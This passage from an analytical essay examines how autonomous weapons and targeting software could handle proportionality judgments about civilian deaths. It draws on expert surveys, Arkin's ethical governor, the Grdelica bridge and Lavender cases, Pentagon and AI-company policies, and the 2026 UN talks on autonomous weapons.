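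Some of the disagreement probably comes from error. Academics' answers shifted when the question mentioned an attack that would kill 30 civilians, although this figure had no bearing on how many deaths were acceptable. The researchers found no such effect among officers. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment in which 331 legal experts assessed targeted killings of suspected terrorists, found that their judgments responded to relevant facts but were also correlated with ideological preferences. That correlation is harder to interpret, because a person's ideology may distort how they weigh lives against military advantage, or may include a defensible view of how much security is worth.

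Kremnitzer suggests stating the military advantage in lives saved wherever possible, so that lives are compared with lives. Suppose destroying a headquarters would kill 40 enemy civilians and save 80 of the attacker's soldiers. The attacker still has to decide how much a soldier's life counts relative to a civilian's. If it counts half as much, the two sides are equal, and a slightly different weight would make one outweigh the other.

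To detect a hard choice, researchers would need to question each person more closely. They could ask an officer for the largest number of deaths that would clearly be acceptable and the smallest that would clearly be excessive. Suppose she answers 20 and 200. They could then describe an attack that would kill 100 people and ask whether attacking or holding fire would be better. If she thinks neither is better, and still thinks so when the expected toll falls to 99, the choice passes the small-improvement test. Someone who attributes such cases to vagueness could accept her answers and say it is unsettled which option is better.

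An attack can be lawful without being the best choice. If the expected harm and the military advantage are on a par, the harm does not outweigh the advantage, so on a natural reading it is not excessive and the attack is lawful. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think the treaty's drafters may have meant to prohibit only extreme cases. Kremnitzer would instead allow an attack only if the advantage is significantly more important than the harm, which would prohibit attacks in hard cases. The choice between these standards determines whether attackers must give up the advantage or civilians are exposed to the harm when neither option is better.

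*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the same experiment, expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on these cases and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. That approach might help in training officers, but it doesn't carry over to a weapon system because a program has no character to develop.

### What a program can check

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed a well-known early design for putting such rules into a weapon. In the late 2000s he and his colleagues proposed an "ethical governor", software that could stop a robot from firing, and tested a prototype in simulation. In outline, it worked like this:

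1. It blocked an attack that broke a prohibition, such as a ban on firing near a protected site, or that no order required.
2. It estimated the civilian harm from different weapons, aiming points and firing positions.
3. It rejected any method that would cause more harm than people had allowed for a target of that military importance.
4. If any methods remained, it looked for one that would destroy the target with as little civilian harm as possible.

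Software is well suited to searching for less harmful methods. If a smaller bomb would destroy the same target and kill fewer people, it is better for both the attacker and the civilians, so no one has to weigh lives against military advantage. But someone does have to weigh them to set the limit on acceptable harm, and the experts in the experiment would have set very different limits. With a limit of 50, the governor would allow an attack expected to kill 50 people and block one expected to kill 51.

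An ensemble like Wang's, which compares the results of several permissible weightings, would at least reveal this problem. Suppose its models' limits ranged from 50 to 500 deaths, the middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters. Every model would allow an attack expected to kill 40 people and block one expected to kill 600. The ensemble would flag any attack expected to kill 51 to 500 people as a hard choice, even though this range leaves out the more extreme half of the answers.

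Armed forces also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians. They base the estimate on factors such as the weapon's blast, the strength of buildings and the number of people likely to be inside. A better estimate can make a choice easy, for instance by showing that a building is empty at night, but it does not settle how many deaths the target is worth. A single figure can also hide differences in risk. An attack that will certainly kill ten people has the same expected toll as one with a 10 per cent chance of killing a hundred, but a commander might reasonably treat them differently. The estimate may also leave out later deaths, such as those in a hospital that loses power.

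During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. This threshold determined who had to make the decision, not how many deaths would be excessive. A program could likewise use an estimate of civilian deaths to send difficult cases to someone more senior.

### Who answers for the deaths?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons is unethical because just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths they cause, and nobody can justly take that responsibility. He reasoned that the programmers cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander cannot control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

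One reply is that a commander who launches an uncontrollable weapon is responsible for launching it. That seems right if she knew it was likely to kill people unlawfully. But the ICTY committee pointed out that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. A commander who relied in good faith on a weapon her superiors had approved might not have committed a crime. The state could still pay compensation, though that would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be answerable.

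Arkin argued that robots might eventually break the law less often than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It also doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait to find out whether an approaching person is armed. If such a robot did kill fewer civilians unlawfully, accepting Sparrow's position would mean letting some people die so that there was always a human being to blame.

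This argument is strong for easy choices that people get wrong, as when soldiers kill prisoners in revenge. It doesn't show that machines have any advantage in a hard choice, where neither attacking nor holding fire is a mistake that a more accurate system would avoid. It therefore supports software that can stop an unlawful attack more than software that decides on its own to launch a doubtful one.

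Someone also needs the authority to settle the hard cases. Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that robots have any normative powers, and a commander's powers are limited too. She can order her own troops to accept danger, but the enemy civilians she may kill have given her no authority over them. The law permits her to make the decision, but it is in no sense theirs. Residents can at least vote out a council that chooses a route for delivery robots, which is a reason to demand more of the commander than of the council.

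In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and his colleagues asked members of the public to judge a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system. Some participants refused to judge machines morally. Among the rest, more than 80 per cent thought the missile should be launched, whichever of the three was deciding.

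Participants still blamed people and machines differently. A human pilot's place in a chain of command can help justify the pilot's decision, but participants were less ready to see a machine as part of such a chain. These results matter for accountability, but we can learn little from them about hard choices, because most participants thought launching the missile was right.

### When there is no time to ask

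Chang would leave a hard choice to a person, but that takes time. When a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia on 12 April 1999, nobody had time to consult a superior about the passenger train that appeared while the laser-guided bomb was in flight. NATO said the person guiding the bomb saw the train less than a second before impact. A critic who studied the video thought there had been more time, but the committee concluded that even on his estimate it was probably less than seven or eight seconds.

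The bridge was still standing, so the same person launched a second bomb at the other end. The train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it too. At least ten people died in the attack. The committee thought the bridge was a legitimate target and agreed that the prosecutor shouldn't investigate, but its members disagreed about whether launching the second bomb was reckless.

A person guided both bombs, so human control was not enough to protect the passengers. A rule made in advance might have helped with the second bomb, by requiring the crew to hold fire once civilians appeared at the target until someone outside the aircraft had reviewed the video. Software could apply such a rule in a fraction of a second, without weighing the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the bridge.

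Deferral can also fail when there are too many cases to review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that early in the war the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

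The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its officers assessed the advantage and expected harm for each target. In December 2024, however, *The New York Times* reported that an order from the first day of the war allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also mentions reports linking military AI to civilian harm in American operations in Iran, but this is a campaign's summary, not independent evidence.

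If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army had settled many of the comparisons before anyone looked at a particular target. A fixed allowance for each rank ignores how much the advantage of killing a militant depends on what he is doing. A junior fighter about to launch a rocket may be a far more urgent target than one asleep at home.

Reviewers are short of time partly because there are too few of them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while 30 officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same time. But more reviewers won't help if they just confirm the system's recommendations, as many participants did in the University of Washington's hiring experiment. They also need the evidence behind a recommendation, the time to question it and a real chance of stopping the attack.

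Reviewing each strike separately can miss the total harm. Suppose an army carries out 500 strikes, each expected to kill 15 civilians. Officers may find each strike acceptable without anyone deciding whether the campaign justifies 7,500 civilian deaths. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had suggested in the Kupreškić case that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might together be unlawful. The ICTY committee replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them, and took the judges to mean that all the civilian victims should be weighed against the campaign's goals. Software that finds targets faster makes that comparison more important, because it can increase the number of strikes that each look acceptable.

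### Holding fire when the comparison is unclear

A program could instead hold fire whenever it is unclear whether the harm would be excessive. Statman and colleagues discuss this policy for human commanders. It would protect enemy civilians, but it could leave the attacker's own civilians exposed or give the enemy time to carry out an unlawful plan. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that states might hold fire in doubtful cases when they face no threat to their existence, and otherwise use their best judgment. The weakness of this proposal is that governments at war easily believe their existence is threatened.

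An enemy could also exploit a policy of never firing in unclear cases. The ICTY committee held that an attacker must take account of civilians near a target even if the other side should have moved them. An army that knew its opponent's weapons followed this policy could put its headquarters in a block of flats with enough residents to make every comparison unclear. The proportionality rule already gives armies some incentive to do this, but a predictable limit in software would make it easier to plan.

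Still, holding fire is a better default for a program than for a commander, because a person can still decide to attack after the program holds fire, while a commander who waits may not get another opportunity. Delay will also often reduce the harm, since the army may be able to strike at night, when the neighbouring offices are empty. Kremnitzer lists postponement among the less harmful alternatives that a commander should consider.

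The default is less suitable for a system that shoots down incoming missiles. It may have only seconds to act, and letting a missile through could kill far more people than the debris from intercepting it. Its designers need to settle such cases beforehand, while they have time to consult the people living underneath.

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who comments on the experiment, would focus less on the permitted number of deaths and more on the precautions taken before and after an attack. He says commanders should gather intelligence, plan to reduce the harm and warn civilians unless a warning would defeat the attack. Whoever knows most about the likely effects should make the decision, and the army should investigate whenever civilians die. Cohen says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted people of breaking the proportionality rule, the attackers had failed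 to take all these precautions. No court has convicted anyone solely because the number of deaths was excessive.

Software can help an army limit and investigate civilian harm, for instance by finding a safer time to attack or preserving evidence. Precautions also protect civilians without requiring anyone to decide how many lives a military advantage is worth. But if civilians would still die under the least harmful method, the army must weigh those deaths against the advantage and decide whether to attack.

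### What governments and companies have agreed

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack, so an officer might exercise this judgment by choosing the area, period and kinds of target beforehand. That may work for warships in an empty sea, but it is much less convincing in a city, where the number of civilians near a target can change after the officer approves the mission.

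Some AI companies have set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year earlier.

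Amodei's objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths destroying a headquarters would justify. OpenAI's restriction depends on what law and policy require, and the Pentagon can change some of those requirements itself.

International rules would be harder for one government to change. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to begin negotiating from a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). At a later meeting, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for meaningful human control or for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the wording under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.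 On 4 September 2026, the United Nations expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with this text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

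The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

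The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would keep machines from deciding on their own whether to kill a suspected militant at home. Hard choices would remain, because a weapon that attacks only bridges or vehicles can still kill the people on or near them. For those weapons, the experts will have to decide whether human judgement means considering each attack or only setting limits in advance, and what must happen when a train comes into view near a targeted bridge.
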